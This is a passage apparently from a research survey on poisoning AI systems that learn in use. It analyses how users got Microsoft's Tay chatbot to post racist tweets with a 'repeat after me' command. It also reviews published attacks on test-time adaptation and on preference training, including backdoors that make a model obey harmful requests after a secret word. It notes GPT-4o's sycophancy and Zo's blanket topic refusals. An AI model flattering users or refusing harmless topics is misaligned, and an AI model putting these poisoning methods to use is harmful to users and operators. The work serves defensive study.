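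According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone posted a link to Tay's account on the message board 4chan a few hours after the launch and urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. At first the board's users tried things more or less at random and laughed at the replies. Almost six hours after their first thread about Tay opened, a Twitter user discovered that the bot would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan about five minutes later.

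Tay began tweeting praise for Hitler, abuse of feminists and conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and then suspended the account.

New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first message and its last. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gave the same count on 24 March and reported more than 50,000 followers. IEEE Spectrum's figure of "more than 95,000" tweets is consistent with both. Tay therefore averaged about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many were offensive.

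Tay came back briefly on 30 March, when Microsoft re-released it by accident, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### What Microsoft disclosed

In its first statement, which Fortune (2016) reported on 24 March, Microsoft described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate. In another statement, quoted in Eticas Foundation's *Microsoft' xenophobic and racist chatbot*, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The first wording suggests that users had changed the bot, but the second is at least as consistent with users misusing a function it already had.

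Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published an apology on 25 March. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported it the same day. Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested Tay, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He added that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

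Lee did not name the vulnerability or, as PCWorld pointed out, explain how the attack worked. He wrote in the post that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people, but this general observation does not establish whether anything inside Tay changed during those 16 hours.

Microsoft has never published a technical account of Tay, so outsiders don't know what kind of model it used, whether it stored users' messages for reuse, or how often, if ever, the company updated it. They have had to rely on surviving tweets, screenshots and Microsoft's publicity.

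### Three explanations for the offensive tweets

Tay may have repeated text on command, or reused stored phrases or phrases from the current conversation. Microsoft's software may also have retrained the model on hostile messages while Tay was online. More than one of these explanations could be true. They differ in whether one user's messages could affect what Tay later wrote to someone else, an effect that would make Tay a case of poisoning.

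| What Tay may have done | Source of the offensive text | Could one user's messages affect Tay's replies to others? | Poisoning by users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text on command | The user's latest message | No | No |
| Reused phrases from public data | Text that Microsoft collected before launch | No | No |
| Reused phrases from the current conversation | The same user's earlier messages | No | Only in a narrow sense, since the effect is confined to that conversation |
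| Reused phrases from a shared store of messages | Any user's earlier messages | Yes | Yes |
| Used a model retrained on users' messages | Patterns in many users' messages | Yes | Yes |

### Repetition on command

The "repeat after me" command is the best documented of these mechanisms. In *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, Walker (2016) called it a poorly conceived piece of programming that let users make Tay post any words they liked. James Vincent of The Verge searched through the tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest had "simply been the result of copying users" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

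The blogger Davi Ottenheimer reported in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) having analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. A user would ask Tay to repeat something, Tay would agree, the user would supply the text, and Tay would post it. The user then took a screenshot of the last message alone, so journalists who saw only the screenshot could easily conclude that Tay had come up with the remark.

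Ottenheimer published no count, only a small sample that the post describes as non-random. "Almost always" is therefore one person's estimate, though it agrees with Vincent's separate search. Microsoft had also deleted many of the worst tweets, so later researchers could not simply repeat the exercise.

The origin of the command is less clear. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student at George Mason University, proposed an answer in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). Chatbot hobbyists had long used ALICE, a free program that answers by matching a user's words against a list of hand-written rules. Thomas found a version of the list with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and inferred that Tay's developers had used ALICE or a similar library and forgotten to remove the rule.

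However, the match is poor. In the rules Thomas found, the program replied to "repeat after me" by refusing to play word games, and the standard online version of ALICE answered with three dots. Only "repeat this" made the program echo the user. A developer could also write such a rule from scratch in a few minutes. Thomas's evidence shows that chatbot builders were familiar with commands of this kind, but it doesn't show what software Tay ran on.

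Users could exploit Tay's handling of pictures in a similar way. In *TayAndYou*, the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, noted that Tay answered photographs of faces with remarks from a small set, so a user could pick a photograph that made a harmless remark offensive. This trick and the repeat command both work on a system that never learns, so in the Berkeley taxonomy they are closer to evasion than to poisoning.

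### Phrases from older tweets or from other users

Not all of Tay's offensive statements were repeated on command. The Guardian found the best-known exception in a long, unremarkable conversation. A user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied with a sentence that linked both Gervais and atheism to Adolf Hitler. New America cites a second offensive answer to a plain question.

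Writers usually call such tweets unprompted. They were replies to questions, but nobody had dictated them. In the Gervais case, nothing earlier in the conversation seems to have suggested the answer either. If so, the material must have come from public data collected before the launch, from other users' messages, or from a model trained on one or both.

The tweet alone doesn't show which. Mind Matters raised the possibility that it was a stray effect of Godwin's law, the observation that the longer an online argument lasts, the more likely a comparison with Hitler becomes. If such comparisons were in the public data, Tay could have produced one without any attack.

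Smerity found some support for this. One of Tay's witty replies almost exactly duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, before Tay's public release. Smerity thought the same was true of most replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, and concluded that Tay had been "toxic before human contact". The post gives examples but no count, so it doesn't show what proportion of the offensive tweets had older originals. Microsoft's website described the public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", according to the copy of The Verge's article in the AI Incident Database, so any offensive originals would have had to get past that filter.

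At least two kinds of system could produce near-copies. One is a program that searches a collection of old exchanges and returns the reply that best fits the new message. The other is a recurrent neural network, which generates a reply to the preceding message one word at a time and may reproduce whole sentences from its training data if it has fitted that data too closely. Smerity guessed that Tay used such a network, like one that Google researchers had trained on film subtitles and help-desk chats. An anonymous online commenter who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay called it a search engine, which better matches the first kind, but nobody has confirmed the claim.

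There is less evidence that Tay picked up phrases from its users. Ethics Unwrapped (2025), a teaching programme at the University of Texas, reports that a user told Tay that an antisemitic conspiracy theory about September 11 was probably true, and that Tay soon tweeted it as fact. Tay may have reused the user's phrase, but the case study gives no times and no full thread, so a user might instead have dictated the tweet. The theory had circulated online for years, so Tay could also have picked it up from public data.

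Fortune described repetition as part of Tay's design. Earlier chatbots such as SmarterChild had repeated users' statements back to them to keep them talking, and Tay seemed to do the same. Repetition within one conversation would explain why people who talked to Tay about Hitler got replies about Hitler, but it would not affect other users who asked about something else.

Many people believed that dictated text also entered Tay's vocabulary, as PCWorld reported. Thomas had at first written the same, but withdrew the claim after looking for later tweets that reused the dictated phrases and finding none. One person's search through a partly deleted record can't rule out reuse, but there is no documented example of it.

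### Retraining on hostile messages

The case that Tay was retrained depends mostly on what Microsoft said about its plans. The company advertised that Tay got smarter with conversation, and used the phrase "as it learns" in its first statement after the failure. Walker, drawing on a developer's launch-day remarks to BuzzFeed, wrote that Tay was programmed to learn from its interactions. According to Tay's website, Microsoft might keep users' anonymised conversations for up to a year to help improve the service.

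These statements make it likely that Microsoft intended Tay to learn from users' messages at some point, but they don't show that it had done so by the first evening. A company that keeps conversations for a year may well retrain its model only every few weeks, after staff have inspected the data. Hostile messages could have altered the model before the shutdown only if Microsoft updated it continuously or at least once within 16 hours. Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning at all.

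The order of events also gives the retraining theory little support. 4chan users had spent hours sending Tay provocative messages before anyone shared the repeat command, and they reported funny replies, not a bot that was steadily turning racist. The worst material seems to have come after users discovered the command.

With a fuller archive of tweets, researchers could better test whether Tay learned from its attackers. They could remove every tweet that followed a repeat command, keep only Tay's replies to harmless messages, and calculate the share that were offensive each hour. That share should rise after the hostile messages arrived if Tay was learning from them, but should be about the same from the first hour if the offensive replies came from older public data. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Even a rise would not be conclusive, because the mix of users and questions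 was also changing.

Microsoft's logs could settle the matter more directly. When a much smaller chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after its launch, its developer went through the logs and traced the behaviour to one abusive user. Microsoft presumably had comparable records but has not published an analysis of them.

The popular claim that users "taught" Tay to be racist therefore goes beyond the evidence. The Verge made this claim in a headline, although its article attributed many of the worst tweets to copying. Users certainly made Tay post offensive text, often by dictating it. For teaching to affect other users, one person's messages would have to shape Tay's later replies to someone else, and no public example traces an offensive reply to this. Metz and Collins used the safer word "coax" in *To give AI the gift of gab, Silicon Valley needs to offend*, where they wrote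 that people had realised they could get Tay to say vile things.

### How Tay became a standard example of poisoning

Security reference works are less cautious. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its "Tay Poisoning" entry classes the event as a real incident and names 4chan users as the attackers. INSS (2026), a July memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, still put Tay first among its real-world cases of data poisoning.

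MITRE describes the attack in four steps. The attackers could send Tay messages through Twitter. Tay used its interactions with users as training data. The attackers used racist language and the "repeat after me" command to skew that data. Tay's algorithms then began to generate similar material, and because of what MITRE calls "internalization" of the language, Tay repeated it unprompted to innocent users.

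The third step describes the repeat command as a way to poison the data. But the command made Tay repeat users' text without any training. It poisoned the data only if the repeated text also entered a dataset that Tay later learned from. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, which defines the technique assigned to Tay, likewise requires the attacker to modify the data or labels that a model uses. The Tay entry gives no evidence that this happened.

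MITRE cites Lee's apology, the 2019 IEEE Spectrum article and two incident databases. The apology doesn't mention poisoned training data. One of the databases, the AI Incident Database, collects press reports and includes a copy of the IEEE Spectrum article. The article is therefore the main support for the claim about internalised language, and MITRE's wording closely follows it.

IEEE Spectrum wrote that Tay "internalized some of the language she was taught by the trolls" and gave one example, the reply about Ricky Gervais. That reply could have come from data collected before the launch, so two later accounts rely on it too heavily.

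An earlier version of the entry has the same problem. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the catalogue that became ATLAS, stated that the attack had poisoned Tay's training data and cited only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. It did not say who had reported the case, whereas the current entry lists Microsoft as the reporter. Microsoft may have given MITRE information that it has not released, but that label may equally refer only to the public apology.

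The classification could still be right. Users certainly attacked Tay, and if it updated from their messages that day, the attack was poisoning, but it isn't certain that it did. The spammers who reported their own mail as "not spam" are a better example from a live service, because Google has described how users' reports feed Gmail's filter and has identified the attempts to skew it.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen the attack

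Lee accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but his apology presented the event as a specific attack that Microsoft had missed despite extensive preparation. Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky disagreed in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), arguing that the outcome was foreseeable and that developers whose software changes through contact with the public have a greater duty of care than developers of ordinary software.

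NDTV recalled an earlier case, Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan that matched players with a partner who might be a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations, and it too picked up racist language after the game became popular on Reddit. It was a small hobby project, but like Tay it invited anyone to talk anonymously to a program that reused what they wrote.

Microsoft also knew that people would try to provoke Tay. New America reports that the bot had prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Thomas found a similar rule for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Yet Fortune saw no sign of an automatic filter for racist labels and common expletives. Both observations fit Lee's claim of "a lot of filtering", since a program can have careful answers for a few topics and still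 post a slur that a user dictates.

Several critics therefore blamed Tay's design. Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had often been abused online, argued that anyone building such a system in 2016 should ask how someone could use it to hurt people. The designer Caroline Sinders, cited by New America, called the problem a design flaw. Smerity thought that a filter for swearing would have caught most of the worst cases, even if Tay still insulted people in other ways.

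Some press coverage understated the attackers' role. Santa Clara University complained that many stories described Tay as a mirror of online conversation and ignored the group that had set out to pollute it. The attackers were culpable because their campaign was deliberate, but that didn't make it hard to predict, particularly on a platform where campaigns of abuse were already common.

How much blame Microsoft deserves for its testing depends partly on how the attack worked. If the vulnerability was the repeat command, a tester could have found it in minutes, and the company could have removed it or checked the repeated text against a list of slurs. Offensive replies that Tay generated from millions of public messages would have been much harder to eliminate. Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, so readers cannot judge which kind of oversight the company was apologising for.

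### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because it had already released a chatbot called XiaoIce in China. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it. On the day of Tay's launch, Vanian (2016) reported 15 million users on the social network Weibo, so the larger number may include other services. Neither Lee nor Vanian defined what counted as a user.

XiaoIce had not caused a comparable scandal. Vanian suggested that this was partly because the authorities and companies police Chinese platforms closely, while Twitter was much more open. On that view, Microsoft had tested its approach on a public far less able to abuse it openly. But the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two bots also differed in language, culture and users, and Microsoft didn't disclose whether XiaoIce had a repeat command or learned from messages in the same way.

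Tay's successor, Zo, was active from 2016 to 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious topics, and left if the user persisted. A topic block works the same way whether an offensive reply would have come from dictation, old tweets or retraining, so Zo's better record doesn't show what went wrong inside Tay. The block also restricted what honest users could talk about. A bot that avoids religion would probably have refused to answer the harmless question about Ricky Gervais.

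## Neural models that change their weights while in use

Microsoft never disclosed whether Tay's model changed while it was online. Several newer kinds of neural network do change during use, but they differ in whether an update affects later results for one input sequence, one user or everyone. The same hostile input can do far more harm if a model uses its altered weights to serve a million people than if it discards its changes after each document.

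### One update rule, several scopes

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most deployed networks keep their weights fixed from one release to the next. A network that learns during use usually changes them by the same rule as in ordinary training:

w′ = w − η ∇L(w; x)

Here w is the current weights, x is the current input, L is a loss that measures how badly the network does on some task, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the rule moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Because the gradient depends on x, anyone who supplies x influences the step.

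| Design | What changes | How long the change lasts | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time adaptation of statistics | Averages that the network uses to rescale its signals | Often one batch of inputs | Everyone with an input in that batch |
| Test-time adaptation of weights | Some or all of the weights | Until the operator resets them | All later users of the shared network |
| Fast-weight memory | A memory inside the network | Until the sequence ends, unless the operator saves it | The user whose sequence it is |
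| Frequent retraining on user feedback | The main weights | Until a later version undoes it | Everyone who uses the new version |

### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. It is meant to restore accuracy when those inputs look unlike the training data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of a network that sorted small pictures into ten categories. The network correctly classified 93% of ordinary pictures, but only 64.8% of pictures with artificial fog and 19.2% of those with altered contrast. After ten batches of foggy pictures, two adaptation methods had raised its accuracy on fog above 80%.

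Many of these methods begin with batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales each internal signal z:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

In an ordinary network, the mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training data and stay fixed. An adapting network recalculates them from the current batch, which may contain images from many users. Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 190 images from honest users, and an attacker adds ten images whose signal is 20. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, an honest user's unaltered image with a signal of 2 is now rescaled to 0.22 instead of staying at 2.

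A widely used method called TENT also adjusts γ and β, using the update rule above. Its loss is the entropy of the network's predictions, which measures uncertainty:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability the network gives to each category. With two categories, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Reducing the entropy makes the network more confident in the category it already rates most likely, whether or not that category is correct. A spam filter that retrained on its own classifications would have the same weakness.

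Cong and colleagues cite uses of test-time adaptation in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. Companies have published little about whether any widely used service adapts this way. The attacks described below were all experiments on public image datasets.

### Malicious images in someone else's batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker picks another user's image and a wrong label for it, then designs malicious images that make the network assign that label when it processes all the images in the same batch.

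With ten malicious images in a batch of 200 photographs altered by artificial noise, blur or weather effects, the attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the network used. With smaller pictures from ten categories, ten malicious images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and it took 40 to exceed 80%.

The attack also worked without a particular target. For the three methods with reported results, making 10% of the photographs malicious raised the error rate on the rest from 43–48% to 70–79%.

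Wu and colleagues assumed an unusually powerful attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knew the network's current weights and could read the other users' images in the batch. Their results are therefore close to a worst case.

They tried two main defences. One was to start from a network that its developers had trained on deliberately misleading images. This helped against small attacks, but 32 malicious images in a batch still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The other defence mixed the batch statistics with the fixed ones from training:

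μ = τ · μ(training) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

With τ = 0.6 and the specially trained networks, attacks using 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time, and accuracy on benign images barely fell. A larger τ gave more protection but reduced the benefit of adapting.

An operator could instead adapt to each image separately, so that one user's input never affected another's prediction. Wu and colleagues did not test such methods because the methods avoid this risk, but noted that they usually perform worse. Large language models mostly use a different kind of normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each word or word fragment, so they don't have this particular link between users in the same batch.

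### Poison that stays in the network

An attack can also affect later batches if the network keeps its adjusted weights. Cong and colleagues tested this with an attack they called TePA, using a much weaker attacker. The attacker could submit images but could not see the network's weights, design or even outputs. The attacker did know which adaptation method the network used, and had a collection of images similar to its training data.

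Researchers attacked four methods, including an early form of test-time training, which gives the network a second task. The method rotates each incoming picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network adjusts its weights to predict the rotation better, which also tends to improve its recognition of objects. The researchers trained a substitute network and altered pictures until the substitute predicted their rotation incorrectly. When the real network adapted to those pictures, it learned misleading features.

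Ten poisoned pictures reduced the model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. When only a tenth of the incoming pictures were poisoned, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, so the clean pictures seem to have repaired or diluted much of the damage.

Resetting the network to its original weights before each picture would stop poison from accumulating, but Cong and colleagues noted that this version of test-time training performs much worse than the one that keeps its changes. They also tried four defences, including training on misleading pictures and reducing the number of colour levels, and found none effective.

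### What a more realistic attacker can do

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argued that both earlier studies had probably exaggerated the danger. An outsider would not normally see other users' images, as Wu's attacker could, or be able to submit all the poisoned images before honest users arrived, as in Cong's experiments. The attacker in the 2024 study knew the network's original weights, which are often public, but not its current ones, and submitted images in between those of honest users.

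The attacker tracked the changing network by keeping a copy and adjusting it after each submission until its predictions matched the service's answers. Poison designed with this copy was often nearly as harmful as poison designed with the real weights, so keeping the current weights secret gave little protection, at least when the service returned its probabilities for every category.

The attacker also kept the network's internal representations of the poisoned images statistically similar to those of ordinary images, so that the poison's effect would carry over to honest users' images. One type of poison made the network uncertain while steering it away from the correct category. Another made it confidently wrong and spread the mistakes evenly across categories, because too many predictions for one category would be easier to counter.

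Half of all incoming images were poisoned in the main tests. The error rates on honest pictures in ten categories were as follows:

| Method | Main safeguard | No attack | Uncertain poison | Confidently wrong poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | None | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | Learns only from confident predictions | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | Averages its weights over time and compares altered copies of each image | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
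| ROID | Keeps mixing in the original weights | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

*A network that never adapted had an error rate of 43.8%.*

TENT did much worse than a network that never adapted, while CoTTA and ROID lost little. The damage to TENT depended heavily on the share of images the attacker poisoned. At 10%, its error rate rose from 20.7% to 39.2%, still slightly better than not adapting. At 20%, it reached 62.2%.

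On larger photographs, the strongest attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, which was still lower than a frozen network's 82.1%. CoTTA and ROID were also less resistant on these photographs, where the most effective attack on each raised its error rate by about 6 percentage points.

Su and colleagues then added safeguards to a basic method that only reduced entropy. Letting the network learn only from predictions above a confidence threshold of roughly 98% cut the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% under uncertain poison, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% under confidently wrong poison. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image brought the two rates to 20.1% and 24.0%. Adding weight averaging brought both to about 20%, close to the rate without an attack.

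Weight averaging works by making the network change more slowly. In these tests, each update moved the averaged weights only 0.1% of the way towards the newest ones. In the centroid detector, giving new points less influence slowed an attacker but didn't reduce how far the attacker could eventually get, so a much longer attack might still succeed against weight averaging.

Some of the other conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker supplied half of the inputs, which few outsiders could do on a busy service. The attacker could also change each poisoned pixel by up to 30% of its full brightness range, about ten times the change that Wu and colleagues called almost imperceptible. Su and colleagues argued that the fog, noise and blur already in the pictures made such changes less noticeable.

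### Attacks on chosen images

A network that suddenly makes many more mistakes, or assigns one label far too often, may attract attention. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) introduces a less conspicuous attack, in which only images carrying a chosen mark, or trigger, get the attacker's label. The trigger might be a patch on a physical object that another user's camera happens to record. The attacker doesn't need to see that image, but must get other images into the same batch.

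The attacker prepares those images on a copy of the original network. In repeated trials, the attacker's program mixes them with marked and ordinary images. It adjusts the prepared images to move predictions for the marked images closer to the chosen label, while trying to keep predictions for the ordinary images unchanged. These two aims conflicted in nearly every trial, so Nguyen and Nguyen prioritized the first.

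When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the attack succeeded about 79% to 96% of the time on small pictures in ten categories, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. On larger photographs, it succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. The overall distribution of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who watched only for an unusual number of predictions in one category would probably have missed the attack.

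A smaller share again made the attack less reliable. The average success rate was about 60% when the share varied randomly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when most batches had a share near 10%.

Several defences gave disappointing results:

| Defence | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Learning only from confident predictions | 80% to 96% |
| Using medians in batch normalisation | 72% to 84% |
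| Removing visible patches before classification | 51% to 66% |
| Weight averaging, with an unchanged attack | About 13% |
| Weight averaging, after the attacker adds blurring, cropping and flipping | About 41% |

*Small pictures in ten categories, with half of each batch supplied by the attacker. The figures for visible patches cover one trigger only.*

The confidence filter failed because the malicious images produced more confident predictions than honest ones. Medians resist a few extreme values, as in the ANTIDOTE traffic monitor, but half of this batch was malicious. Weight averaging worked best until Nguyen and Nguyen altered the malicious images. They did not design the attack specifically against averaging, so an attacker who targeted it might do better.

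The trigger attack is consistent with the stronger defensive results that Su and colleagues reported, because the attackers had different goals. Su and colleagues tested an attacker who wanted to increase errors on honest users' images in general, usually through lasting changes to the network. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker tried to change how the network classified a few images in the same batch, where the shared statistics take effect immediately.

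### When separate devices share what they learn

Giving each customer a separate network would limit how many people each update affects, but some designs combine the separate networks again. In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server. The server averages these changes and sends back a new shared network. This keeps each client's data private, but a poisoned change from one client can reach all the others through the shared network.

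In *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), Iftee, Hasan and colleagues tested this arrangement with ten clients that adapted to incoming pictures. Five were malicious and poisoned half of the pictures in each of their batches, so 25% of all pictures were poisoned. The attacker saw only the common network and its own data, and estimated the other clients' contributions from how that network had changed in earlier rounds.

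With TENT and simple averaging, accuracy on the honest clients' pictures fell from 81.2% to 78.0% for ten categories and from 68.1% to 55.2% for a hundred. Honest clients that adapted alone lost only 1.4 percentage points for a hundred categories, so most of the damage apparently came from sharing.

CoTTA, which had held up well in Su's tests, did worse here. Honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.6% to 74.8% with ten categories and from 65.9% to 50.7% with a hundred. Iftee and colleagues attributed this to CoTTA adjusting more of the network's weights. But honest clients using CoTTA also lost 3.3 and 4.5 percentage points without any sharing. Poison on other clients' devices cannot have caused that loss, so the experiment may overstate how much the attack damaged CoTTA.

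The experiment tested four methods the server could use to combine the clients' changes, and with TENT the results differed by less than half a percentage point. These methods address differences between honest clients, and none was designed to reject malicious changes. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary averaging spreads poison, but it did not test how well a specialised defence would contain it.

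### Rewriting a memory while reading

Fast weights serve as a network's memory. The network rewrites them while it processes an input, but its main weights stay fixed. Sun, Li and colleagues proposed one version, the test-time-training layer, in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). This layer is part of a language model and works differently from the picture-rotation method that Cong and colleagues attacked. Google researchers Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni described another in *Titans* (2024).

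The simplest such memory is a matrix W. To store something, the network turns the current word or word fragment into a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers. To retrieve it later, the network multiplies W by the key. The loss measures how far the retrieved value is from the one it should store:

L = ½‖Wk − v‖²

Applying the update rule gives

W′ = W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

If the key has length 1 and the step size is 1, retrieving with the same key now gives

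W′k = Wk − (Wk − v) = v

One write replaces whatever the memory held under that key. For example, if W = (3, 0), the key (1, 0) retrieves 3. Writing 8 under that key changes W to (8, 0). A key at right angles, (0, 1), still retrieves 0. But a partly similar key, (0.6, 0.8), now retrieves 4.8 instead of 1.8, so a write can also change what the network retrieves with similar keys.

Many designs also make the memory fade. If it loses 1% at every step and no later write uses a similar key, the fraction of a write that remains after 100 steps is

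0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 500 steps, less than 1% of a write remains. Real models usually adjust the step size and the rate of fading for each word. Titans also adds momentum, so a surprising input also affects the next few writes.

Most layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models, released in February 2026 with downloadable weights, use a matrix memory with a similar update. The remaining layers use ordinary attention, which keeps a separate record of each earlier word, so overwriting the matrix would not erase everything the model has read.

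Nobody appears to have published a measured attack on the memory of a test-time-training layer or of Titans. Judging by the equations, a hostile passage in a long document could overwrite an earlier fact or instruction if it produced keys similar to the earlier ones. But an attacker controls the text, not the keys, and the rest of the network might compensate. Results from image classifiers can't settle the question, because those attacks depended on shared batches or on changes that persisted between users.

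The memory normally starts fresh with each sequence, so a hostile document would affect only the person whose model is reading it. The harm could still be serious if the model were handling that person's e-mail or money. If an operator saved the memory between sessions, the effect could persist into the user's later sessions. If the operator merged many users' memories into the main weights, one user's text could affect everyone.

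### Retraining language models on user feedback

Language model companies already use feedback to change the weights all users share, although usually by releasing a new version rather than updating after each conversation. Cursor, which makes programming software, said in September 2025 that it retrained its code-completion model on whether users accepted its suggestions and released new versions several times a day. In March 2026 it described a similar process for its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours.

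In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company withdrew it within days, and there was no known attacker. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which may have weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. The incident shows that user ratings can help change a live model's behaviour for everyone, but it does not show that a few hostile users could choose the change.

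Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of several stages open to poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on it by an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers, as an ordinary user can.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two responses, one of which contains a false statement. The attacker then rates the model's answer up if it contains the false statement and down if it doesn't. After preference training on these ratings, the model was more likely to produce the false statement, even for people whose prompts did not mention it. The researchers used the method to insert invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits. They trained the models themselves, so the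 experiment does not show whether a commercial provider's checks would have removed the ratings.

The attack resembles the "repeat after me" trick that users played on Tay, except that here the rating turned the dictated text into training data. A provider could discard ratings of answers whose content the user had supplied, but it would also lose ratings that may be useful from honest users who ask models to rewrite or choose between texts.

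A broader attack may need a much larger share of the data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied malicious raters who tried to make a model comply with any harmful request that included a secret word. For models with up to 13 billion weights, the raters had to corrupt about 5% of the preference data, or 50,000 ratings in a set of a million, for the effect to survive the whole training process.

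Teaching a model an invented fact could take far fewer ratings than changing its general behaviour, because honest users are unlikely to have rated any answers about that fact. Rare words in SpamBayes were easy to poison for the same reason. Limiting the number of ratings from each account may therefore protect less against a single false statement than against a general change in behaviour.

Providers can also look for patterns across each person's ratings. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared ways of filtering feedback to chatbots in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). Methods that assessed a user's whole record generally worked better than those that assessed each example alone, since malicious users tended to misbehave repeatedly. Someone who opened a new account after every few ratings would leave much less of a record to assess.

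## What the cases share, and which lessons carry over

In every case except perhaps Tay's, outsiders could change the system's later decisions by getting data into its next update. The systems have little else in common technically. SpamBayes counted words, the centroid detector averaged points, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how Tay worked.

| Case | What changed, and how often | Who supplied the labels | Attacker's share | Effect | Would ordinary monitoring have shown it? | Evidence |
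|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, dictionary attack | Word scores, weekly | People, correctly | 1% of messages | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified | Yes | Experiment |
| SpamBayes, focused attack | Word scores, weekly | People, correctly | About 6% of messages | 60% of target messages mislabelled | No | Experiment |
| Gmail | Spam classifier, interval undisclosed | Users, including spammers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Google noticed at least four attempts | Live |
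| Microsoft's antivirus product | Signatures, within about a day | Automated analysis | Unknown (about 300 files) | False alarms on genuine software, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers | Yes, but only after the harm | Live |
| Backbone monitor | Normal traffic directions, weekly | Nobody | Link traffic up 5% a week | About half of floods on the poisoned route missed after three weeks | No | Experiment |
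| Centroid detector | Average, after every accepted point | Nobody | 6% to 16% of requests | One exploit accepted | Probably not | Proof and experiment |
| Water-plant monitor | Network weights, at each retraining | Nobody | All new readings from one sensor | Most of seven attacks hidden | No | Experiment |
| MovieLens | Similarities between users, recalculated offline | Users, including fake ones | 1.3% of users, a quarter of ratings | Target films in the top 40 up from 0.6 to 11.5 of 22 | Hardly | Experiment |
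| Fake co-visits | Co-visit counts, within days | Nobody | Unknown | Recommendations changed on 41 of 50 app pages and 7 of 100 YouTube pages | Unknown | Researchers' tests on live services |
| Tay | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Racist and antisemitic tweets, many of them dictated | Yes, within hours | Live, but learning unproven |

*Ordinary monitoring here means overall error rates, alarm counts and complaints.*

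The attackers' shares are hard to compare across cases because they are measured in different units. The dictionary messages, for example, were 1% of the mail but contained well over half of its words.

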